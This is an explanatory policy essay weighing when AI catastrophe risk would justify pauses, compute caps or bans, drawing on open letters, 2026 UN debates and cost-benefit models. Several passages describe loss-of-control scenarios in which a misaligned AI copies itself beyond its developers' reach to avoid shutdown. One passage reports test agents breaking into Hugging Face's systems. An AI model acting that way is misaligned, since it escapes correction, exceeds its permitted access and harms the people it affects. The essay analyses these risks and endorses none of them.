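# When AI Risk Would Justify Emergency Measures: Weighing the Case, Setting Triggers and Reading the Evidence

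## What is being decided, and how the question arose

An emergency measure for artificial intelligence is a restriction on developing or using AI that people would consider too burdensome or too coercive in normal times. Examples include a halt to training new models and a worldwide ban that states back with force. Some researchers, company heads and politicians believe that advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe, and that ordinary lawmaking would come too late to prevent it. Others reply that the evidence does not support such measures, or that the measures would do more harm than the danger itself. The dispute became public in March 2023. By September 2026 it had reached the United Nations Security Council, where the heads of two leading AI companies asked governments for safeguards and the United States answered that it saw no reason to pause.

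### The technology in plain words

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, when campaigners said nobody should train a more capable model. By late 2026, GPT-4 was several generations old. A rule that names a particular model therefore becomes outdated quickly, whereas the scope of a rule about "the frontier" changes as the technology advances.

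Developers produce an AI model by training it. They start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers until the model can predict enormous amounts of text and other data well. Further rounds of training reward the model for giving answers people prefer or for completing tasks. Much of the worry about AI starts from the fact that nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so developers have to find out afterwards how the model behaves.

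Computing power, or compute, is the calculation that chips perform when a developer trains a model or when anyone runs it. Training a frontier model takes data centres full of specialised chips. These are expensive, physical and fairly hard to hide, which is why so many proposals for limiting AI are proposals for limiting compute. But AI companies also use compute to run finished models in their own research, and a limit on training alone would not cover that use.

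An AI agent is a model that someone has connected to tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account, and set to work on a goal over many steps without asking a person at each one. This means an agent can try to break into a server, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to do it.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, evaluators might ask an agent to break into a mock company network and record whether it succeeds. Success shows that the agent has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because better tools or instructions might have let it succeed.

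### Three kinds of catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" in this debate covers at least three different events: mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, and human extinction. People on both sides often speak of them as a single "AI risk." Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, touched on all three in one Security Council session.

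Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The usual account begins with misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Developers can repair a misaligned system as long as they can switch it off or retrain it. If the system is capable enough to prevent that, for instance by copying itself to computers its developers do not run, the mistake becomes permanent. Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). When an agent escapes from a test and engineers then shut it down, the incident falls well short of loss of control, but people may still read it as a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event that shows a larger danger is real.

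In mass-casualty misuse, a model does what a user who wants to kill many people asks of it, so the risk exists even if the model is not misaligned. Biological weapons are the standard example because the knowledge needed to make them has been a barrier, which a capable model might lower. Amodei asked the world's countries to agree not to let AI build such weapons.

In a seizure of power with AI, the systems also obey, and a company, a state or a faction inside a government uses them to take power that nobody else can contest. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse. Obedient AI systems could do some of their work. Altman and Amodei made the point more mildly, asking the world to make sure that power over AI does not end up with one company or country. This danger fits the word "catastrophe" less neatly than the others, since it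 might kill nobody and would still leave a very small number of humans in charge. It is on the list because it might be just as hard to undo as the others.

### The range of measures

At the mild end, governments can require that outside evaluators test a model before its release. A waiting period requires a developer to wait a fixed time before using a new model to develop further models. A compute cap limits the computing power used for training or for AI research. A pause halts the training or development of more capable models, either for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. At the extreme end, an international ban backed by force would outlaw such development everywhere, and states would be ready to attack facilities that continued it.

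"Pacing" means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Waiting periods and compute caps are ways to do this. Company heads adopted the term in 2026.

### From an open letter to the Security Council

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to it quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI in general. They cited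 human cloning and the modification of inherited human genes as technologies that society had held back.

The signatories took part of their argument from OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of compute. They replied that this point had arrived. They did not say what should happen if the protocols were not ready when the six months ended.

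Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures in the first days, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000, but the labs continued training models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He set out his reasons in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky argued that people in most fields can learn from failure and try again, but that the first serious failure with an AI far more capable than its makers would kill everyone, so they would have to get it right on the first critical attempt. He thought research on making AI safe was so far behind research on making it powerful that no such attempt could succeed in any reasonable time. A six-month halt makes little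 sense on that view, so he called for a worldwide halt with no end date. He wrote that nuclear-armed countries should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. He also wrote that a policy change on that scale would feel like a miracle.

Yudkowsky's enforcement clause drew more attention than the premises it entirely depends on. Accepting a small risk of nuclear war is the lesser evil if extinction is the expected result of continuing AI development, but it is reckless if extinction is a remote possibility.

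The next large appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, came on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do the work safely and keep the result under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. The institute lists 71,390 signatures on the statement's own site but 134,015 in its list of letters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety, and grouped the statement with the Center's own 2023 letter on extinction risk.

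The 2025 signatories set conditions in advance for ending the measure, which the 2023 signatories had not done. However, they did not name anyone to judge whether the conditions had been met, or any means of enforcement. The definition of superintelligence was also loose. The statement's preamble describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks". A developer could meet that much lower standard while staying well short of the preamble's.

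The signatories did not agree on what they were asking for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, but the text uses the word "prohibition". Both readings are fair, because a ban that ends when developers prove safety is much the same as a licence that begins when they prove it. Both put the burden of proof on the developer. The institute also released a US poll in which 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported leaving development unregulated.

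The argument began to draw on real incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in a test that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. A UN-backed scientific panel responded by warning that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). In mid-September, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) described growing alarm inside the industry after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. By the time ABC News published *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), Amodei and Altman had both called for slower development.

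Governments took up the subject at the UN General Assembly the same month. On 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued a statement, published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and they asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That last request describes a trigger, an observable event chosen in advance to start a stronger measure, but the leaders named no thresholds and the only consequence was a meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*,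 counted 21 countries a day later. Neither the United States nor China, the two countries that dominate AI development, was on the Finnish president's list.

Ahead of the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and inequality, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). On 22 September he asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", as Slodkowski reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). President Trump told the assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate the technology.

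The Security Council met on AI the next day. Amodei asked for common testing standards and for ways to verify what models can do, while Altman asked for fast and accurate reporting of incidents. Both said they would slow down if safety required it. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that each company had released new models in the week since its chief first called for pacing. This does not prove bad faith, since both men had promised to slow down when they recognised a threat, not to stop releasing models. But a listener can infer little from the word "pacing" until somebody attaches a number or a condition to it.

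Campaigners such as Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wanted more. He welcomed the speeches but also demanded licensing, criminal liability for executives, the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their more capable successors. Diplomats have taken smaller steps. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, the signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and said they aimed to lay the foundations for "safe adoption".

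### Three questions in one

Bengio told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent," according to the Reuters report *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He made two claims, that the dangers are real and that they are imminent, and each needs its own evidence. So does a third claim, that a pause would help, which people usually add when they hear his statement in a debate about a pause.

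One question is whether the danger is real, meaning that AI systems could cause one of the catastrophes by a route that someone can describe and test. Trump, who has called fears about AI a "hoax", disputes that it is real.

Whether the danger is near depends on how long a response takes as well as on when the danger is expected. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate, a danger four years away is too close for a treaty. Someone who thinks loss of control is possible but decades off can consistently oppose a pause today and still want governments to agree on a trigger now, while agreement is easy to reach.

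The decision depends partly on whether the proposed measure would reduce the danger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to build new global governance. Someone could accept every warning Altman and Amodei gave and still agree with him, if they expected a pause in one country to give the lead to less careful developers in another. They would then need to explain what to do instead. Supporters of a pause also have to show what would be safer at the end of it than at the beginning.

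The answers can also differ by catastrophe. A halt to training might give people more time to prevent loss of control, but it would not stop them from misusing a model they have already downloaded. A compute cap that leaves a single government in charge of the largest data centres might lower the risk of misuse but raise the risk that someone seizes power.

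## Working out how likely a catastrophe must be

Governments already decide how much to pay for small cuts in people's risk of dying, for example when they set standards for drinking water or car brakes. The same arithmetic gives a first answer for AI. An emergency measure lowers the probability of a catastrophe by some amount. Multiplying that amount by the loss the catastrophe would cause gives the loss that the measure prevents on average. The measure pays if

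fall in probability × loss > cost

which means that the fall in probability has to be larger than the cost divided by the loss.

The test uses how much a measure would reduce the risk, whereas most public argument is about how high the risk is. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% and a badly enforced pause lowers it to 19.99%, a reduction of only a hundredth of a percentage point. Another measure might lower a 0.5% risk to 0.3%, a reduction twenty times as large. So even someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can support a particular measure. The level of risk still matters indirectly, because a high risk leaves more to remove.

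### A worked example

US government agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* This figure measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

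There are about 340 million Americans, so a catastrophe that killed all of them would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. A year-long measure that takes 3% of US output costs about $0.93 trillion. The measure is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.027 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 3,700, which is the cost divided by the loss. Each American would give up about $2,700 for a reduction of one in 3,700 in their risk of being killed, and regulators already trade money for safety at that rate.

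Lost lives may add more to the cost of the delay than lost output does. If the delay also holds back AI medicine that would have saved 300,000 lives, those lives add $3 trillion, and the required reduction in risk rises to about 0.12 percentage points. Both the 3% and the 300,000 are illustrative assumptions, but the 300,000 affects the answer more, and people disagree about it far more.

Both thresholds are low compared with the risks that worried researchers describe, but a short delay may not reduce the risk much. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible, but argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A one-year measure can pass the test without achieving that. It still needs a believable account of how people would use that year to reduce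 the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point.

### Costs and losses outside the sum

The worked example counts only Americans. If a measure that the United States pays for also protects the other 95% of humanity, the threshold falls substantially. It falls further for anyone who gives weight to people not yet born. But a price per life cannot measure the harm from a seizure of power or a loss of control that kills nobody.

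The example also undervalues pauses because it assigns no value to postponing a catastrophe. If a life with 40 years remaining is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, and a year of all American lives is worth $85 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a measure that only delays it by a year is worth $8.5 trillion on average, which is more than the example's whole cost, including lost medicine. The value of pure postponement therefore does depend directly on the level of risk.

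Freedom is harder to put a dollar value on. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) quoted the technology newsletter Stratechery, whose author would rather "roll the dice" than accept national or global regulation of intelligence: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." Reece was not sure he agreed. People who do agree can still use the test. Someone who would accept an extra 1% risk of death to avoid such a regime values avoiding it at $100,000. If every American felt that way, the measures would have to reduce the risk by an additional percentage point to be justified.

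A measure may also create new dangers. A commenter replying to the pause campaigner Holly Elmore, in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, put the risk from misaligned AI at about 5% and worried that heavy regulation would hardly lower it while making permanent totalitarianism more likely. Regulation could then raise the total risk of catastrophe. The test should therefore use the net reduction in risk across all catastrophes.

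### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The worked example treats the benefits lost by delaying AI as fixed. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asked how large those benefits would have to be to justify a risk of extinction. In the paper's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, from the 2% that Americans are used to, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones calls "completely made up". Jones uses the model to work out how long people should keep using the AI.

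They should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the danger. With 10% growth and 1% risk, that point comes when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth $250,000, about six times a year's consumption of about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar, so when to stop depends on how fast it rises.

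Economists describe this with a number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. With γ at 1, the ratio climbs so slowly that people should keep going for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start with either value of γ.

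According to the slides for a talk by Jones (2025), the intuition is that rich people need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

In Jones's second model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at the start and is safe afterward. The table shows the largest risk that people should accept in exchange for AI's benefits.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and death rates halved |
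|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk when γ is 2 or 3, because there is a ceiling on how much good consumption can do anyone. Halving the death rate and risking extinction both change the chance of being alive, so the benefit of better medicine does not shrink as people get richer. An economist should therefore be very cautious if they expect AI to deliver mainly goods, but accept a lot of danger if they expect it to cure cancer and heart disease.

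Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI benefits people. The acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only raises consumption, but it can rise above 90% if AI halves death rates, since future people would live longer too.

These percentages come from comparing using AI with never using it, so they are not thresholds for a pause. Jones says that it may be best to wait while safety work brings the risk down. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to pauses. Houlden added a correction for a coding error in August 2025, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each individual faces the same odds. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would want lower cut-offs.

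### How much is it worth spending?

Jones's 2025 paper comes closer to the decision governments face. It starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual output per person of about $85,000.

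Spending cannot remove all of the risk, so Jones adds assumptions about how much it can remove. In the central case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, at most half of that risk is removable, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the March 2025 draft finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year for the ten years. Across 10 million runs with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, and in a third of the runs the best amount is zero, mostly because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

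The 15.8% figure fails the simple test at the start of this section. Spending at that rate for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, so the programme costs about four times what it saves. The draft seems to make a units error. It values a life at 180 years of consumption, but counts the consumption lost over ten years of spending as if it were lost over one.

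The willingness to pay $100,000 still holds, but it doesn't justify a large budget unless the spending reduces the risk enough. On Jones's central assumptions, spending 3% of a year's output would cut the risk by only about 0.01 percentage points, short of the 0.03 that the worked example requires. If the starting risk were 10% and spending removed the same share of it, the cut would be 0.1 points, enough to justify the lost output but not quite the lost medicine. Large spending is justified only if the risk is well above 1% or can be reduced more cheaply than Jones assumes.

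### Counting the deaths that delay causes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make the dangers of advanced AI widely known, examined the case for hurrying its development in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Critics of AI often compare its development to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a dangerous operation for a heart patient, who may die on the table but will certainly die without surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from causes that a superintelligence might learn to treat.

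His first calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching immediately increases their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If a successful superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

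People can delay AI without giving it up forever, so Bostrom also asks how long they should wait while safety research reduces the risk. Some of his results are below.

| Annual fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
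| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Each year, the risk falls by a share of whatever remains. Waits are longest when research is slow but still useful, because people need not wait long if it is very fast and gain little by waiting if it achieves almost nothing. Bostrom also tries a version in which people value each future year 3% less than the one before. Some of the waits then become much longer, and people should never launch if the risk is 50% and never falls.

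The table's figures depend on the assumption in Bostrom's model that people have 40 years left on average, so everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in any year before launch. A year's wait is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by about a fortieth, say from 80% to 82%. That is two percentage points, compared with 0.12 in the worked example. The worked example attributes 300,000 American deaths to a year's delay, while Bostrom's model attributes 8.5 million, or one American in 40.

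The second number is too high for a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or fewer than 1 in 130 of the world's population. A constant rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan but more than three times the present number of deaths. With the real death rate, a year's wait at a 20% risk would have to lower that risk by about 0.6 percentage points. This is still five times the figure in the worked example, and it assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of that level would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials.

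In most versions of the model, the best policy is not the pause that campaigners want. Bostrom usually advises moving fast until the system exists, then holding it back for months or a few years before using it widely, because he expects researchers to learn most about safety once they can study the real system. This works only if an unreleased system is fairly safe to keep. If it could escape during testing, or if its developers were already using it to build a successor, much of the danger would come before the pause began.

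In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. The label fits the first calculation better than the later ones, some of which support waiting a decade. A more serious problem is that the calculation gives the same result for a 97% chance that everybody dies as for a plan to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for centuries, and few people would accept that plan.

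In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and he warns in a note to the online version that an overall judgement would need to include other factors. Even people now alive want things that a count of life-years leaves out. In the discussion below the paper, one commenter mentioned wanting their children to be happy and the world not to end. Wanting one's children to be happy usually favours a longer wait, while concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one.

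### Are the probabilities too small to act on?

Multiplying a probability by a loss has a known weakness. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. However little you trust him, he can name a sum large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Yudkowsky named this puzzle Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth a life of faith. Opponents of emergency measures see the same trick in arguments about AI risk, where the loss is so vast that any probability, however flimsy, seems to justify any sacrifice.

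The trick does not work with the numbers used so far. A loss of $3,400 trillion is finite, and cutting the risk of it by one in a billion is worth only $3.4 million. Even in Jones's generous calculation, the best budget is zero if the risk of extinction is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same. The objection becomes much stronger when people count future generations. With ten trillion future lives in place of 340 million present ones, the $0.93 trillion measure would be worth its cost if it cut the risk by one part in a hundred million. Nobody could show that a policy lowers the risk by that amount, or that it doesn't raise it instead. This is a good reason to check whether the case for a measure holds up when only present lives are counted.

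The probabilities that worried experts give are not tiny either. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%. The median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These numbers may be wrong, but someone who thinks so needs to argue why, rather than dismiss them as a Pascal's mugging.

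The objection has more force against estimates of how much a measure would reduce the risk. A person can believe in a 10% danger and have no idea whether a one-year pause would make it 9.9% or 10.1%. Car-safety officials can compare crashes before and after a new rule, but no comparable data exist for human extinction. The estimate has to rest on a description of how the measure would work, such as which research would get done in the time gained and who would continue developing AI despite the pause. A weak description should not be excused because the potential loss is large.

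### Would precaution forbid the pause too?

Some people would rather not multiply at all when the probabilities are this uncertain. The precautionary principle, in its strong form, forbids an activity that might do serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected this version because it forbids everything, including regulation and inaction, which can also do serious harm. For catastrophes, he defended a narrower principle: when officials cannot put probabilities on the outcomes, and one option has a much worse worst case than the others, they should lean towards avoiding that worst case, while considering the downsides of doing so.

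Applied to AI, this seems to favour a pause, since the worst result of continuing is extinction and the worst result of stopping is a poorer world. Bostrom disputes that stopping is so mild, describing the choice as one "between different risky trajectories", because a world without superintelligence still faces engineered pandemics and other new weapons, with less help against them. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that too long a pause could leave people facing other existential risks that AI might have helped them avoid, and that a national or badly enforced pause could hand the lead to others. If states enforce a ban by attacking data centres, the worst case also includes nuclear war.

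So there is a catastrophe on each side, and we cannot use the principle to choose between them without some idea of which is more likely, even though it was supposed to work without probabilities. It also fits this case badly. The philosopher John Rawls thought worst-case reasoning made sense only for people who care little about what they might gain above a secure minimum, but someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure cares a great deal about that gain.

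The principle is still useful when only one of the two worst cases can be reversed. People can end a mistaken pause, but they cannot undo extinction. If that difference is real, it is a reason to lean towards stopping even when the estimates are poor.

### Is too much regulation the cheaper mistake?

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, a post of 10 November, Grace (2026), who led the survey of AI researchers, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She likens refusing to stop for fear of never restarting to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out for fear of never getting warm again. She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say.

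Three weeks later, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) took the opposite view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. The writer argues that investment is driving most of the recent progress and that investors frighten easily, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest. AI would then advance only through the steady improvement of computer chips. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, because everyone alive would die of other causes.

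This argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If chips keep improving, training a given model keeps getting cheaper, and eventually somebody can do it without a boom. PauseAI quotes an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys would grow sixteenfold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. The estimate's source gives this growth as a reason to fear a pause, since a sudden restart on much better chips could be dangerous. The growth is also a reason to doubt that AI would stay stopped. But PauseAI also wants to halt the relevant chip improvements, and wolajacy's fear is more reasonable under that kind of pause.

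Grace's critics have some support from history. The researcher Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, believes that societies generally regulate technology too heavily and expects them to do the same with AI, so that each new push for rules makes the error worse. Nuclear power, for example, was valuable and nobody forgot about it, yet some countries that turned against it went decades without building a reactor. Campaigners also disagree about the political effects of acting early. Some warn that a needless pause might cause a backlash that makes the next one harder to get, while the post *AI pause* argues that people who have paused once will find it easier to do again.

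If a pause might become permanent, the acceptable chance of that depends on how bad it would be never to have advanced AI, which can be estimated from Jones's table of cut-offs. If people should accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction to get AI, then losing AI for good is about 4.9% as bad as extinction. Leaving other costs aside, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worthwhile even with a 20% chance of never restarting. If AI would halve death rates, the acceptable chance of never restarting drops to between 3% and 4%. On Bostrom's assumption of 1,400-year lives, it is about 1%, and Grace's asymmetry almost disappears.

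The word "minuscule" is therefore defensible for someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer, but it is wrong for someone who expects AI to end ageing, unless development is nearly certain to restart after a pause. The chance of a restart depends partly on the terms of the pause. PauseAI sets no date and would resume development only when it becomes possible to build "provably safe AI", so its pause would never end if such a proof turned out to be impossible.

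## Deciding how much proof to wait for

The calculations so far compare acting with never acting, but governments can also wait a year, learn more and then decide. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued for a version of this. He saw "a decent chance" that the world would eventually need much stronger action, but wrote that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that had a chance of working. Until then he wanted limited rules and an effort to learn whether the evidence supported more. By September he was calling for slower development, but people who oppose a pause can still hold his January view.

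Amodei set this bar for governments, not companies. Unlike voluntary safety measures, laws coerce people who doubt the danger, and he acknowledged that those people might be right.

Evidence can meet one part of the standard without meeting the others. A danger is concrete when someone can describe who or what would cause the harm, and how. A test in which a model guided a novice through making a pathogen would count, but the general argument that capable AI will seek power would not. Amodei thinks people mistake that argument for proof. Yet his essay also describes a form of misalignment for which "we don't need a specific narrow story". In this form, models pick up many strange behaviours in training, some of which may be persistent and destructive, and testing may not reveal them. Such a danger may never become concrete in advance, in which case the standard would never allow strong action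 against it.

Some measures require more specific knowledge than others. Officials who want to restrict one dangerous capability have to know which one. They can order a pause without knowing, because a pause stops dangerous and harmless work alike. They would lose more useful work as a result, and would still need specific knowledge to decide when to end the pause.

### Imminence and the last chance to act

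Lawyers have argued about the word "imminent" since 1837, when British forces from Canada burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat carrying arms to Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote in 1841 that a state claiming self-defence must show that its need to act was "instant, overwhelming" and left it no other option and no time to deliberate. Its response must also have gone no further than that need required. This became the Caroline test, which lawyers still use to judge whether a state may use force against an attack that has not begun.

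Applied literally to AI, the test would rule out almost every emergency measure, since nobody can pass a law or negotiate a treaty with no moment for deliberation. By the time a government could meet the test, it could do little except switch off machines.

Brandis (2017), in *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law*, set out a rival reading of imminence when he was Australia's attorney-general. He thought a state should ask whether it has reached the "last feasible window of opportunity" to stop an attack, however far off the attack might be. In one of his examples, a government knows that terrorists have planted bombs but does not know where. The group's phone calls usually stop at some point before a detonation, and they have just stopped. Under a strict reading, the government must hold back because it cannot show that the explosion is near, but Brandis's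 reading allows it to act if it might not get another chance.

Wilmshurst (2005) had already taken a similar position in *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, written for the think tank Chatham House, stating that "it must be necessary to act before it is too late". Wilmshurst also considers the gravity of the threat, including whether it involves weapons of mass destruction, but rejects force against threats that have not yet taken shape, partly because nobody could judge afterwards whether the force had been lawful. Brandis, too, requires an attacker who is "clearly committed" to attacking.

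Rights Watch (UK) rejected even this much flexibility when Britain took a similar position in 2017, arguing in *Most significant shift in a generation* that a threat has to be immediate, specific and identifiable. The legal forum Just Security found it unclear how the last-chance question fits with the other factors Australia says it considers, such as the probability and scale of an attack. It also noted that one of those factors can favour waiting, because using more harmful force now may be unlawful if a less harmful defence is likely to work later.

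Self-defence law governs force between states, so it applies directly only to the most extreme AI measure, an attack on another country's data centres. It would justify such an attack poorly, because a laboratory training a model usually doesn't intend to attack anybody. For other measures the law is only an analogy, and the last-chance reading suits them better. A treaty may take years to negotiate, and Amodei thought in January that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help.

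In Brandis's example, though, the government is certain that the bombs exist. Nobody is that certain about AI, so governments also have to decide how much risk to run in order to learn more.

### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, meaning that AI will cause a catastrophe unless the government takes some measure. The catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the measure. (The ratio was about 865 to 1 in the earlier worked example, once lost medicine was included.) Suppose also that a year's research would settle whether the danger is real.

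Acting now costs 1 unit for certain. Waiting costs nothing in the 90% of cases where there turns out to be no danger. In the other 10%, either the catastrophe strikes during the year, at a cost of 1,000, or the government learns the truth in time and takes the measure, at a cost of 1. If q is the chance that a real danger strikes during the year, the average cost of waiting is

0.1 × (1,000q + 1 − q) = 0.1 + 99.9q

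This is less than 1 only if q is below about 0.9%. If a real danger were equally likely to strike at any time in the next 50 years, q would be 2% and the government should act now. Waiting would be better only if the danger were spread over more than 110 years.

The limit changes a great deal with the starting numbers. The table shows the highest q at which waiting is still the better choice.

| Chance that the danger is real | Catastrophe costs 1,000 times the measure | 100 times | 10 times |
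|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | always wait | always wait |
| 10% | 0.9% | 9.1% | always wait |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11% |

With a 10% chance of danger and a ratio of 10 to 1, the expected loss from doing nothing is 1 unit, the same as the loss from the measure itself. Acting now could at best prevent as much harm as it causes, so it makes sense to wait for better evidence however near the danger is. Someone who expects AI to halve death rates is in this position when considering a permanent ban, because on Jones's figures they should see losing AI as more than a quarter as bad as extinction, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. They might still support a one-year pause if they trusted it to end after a year.

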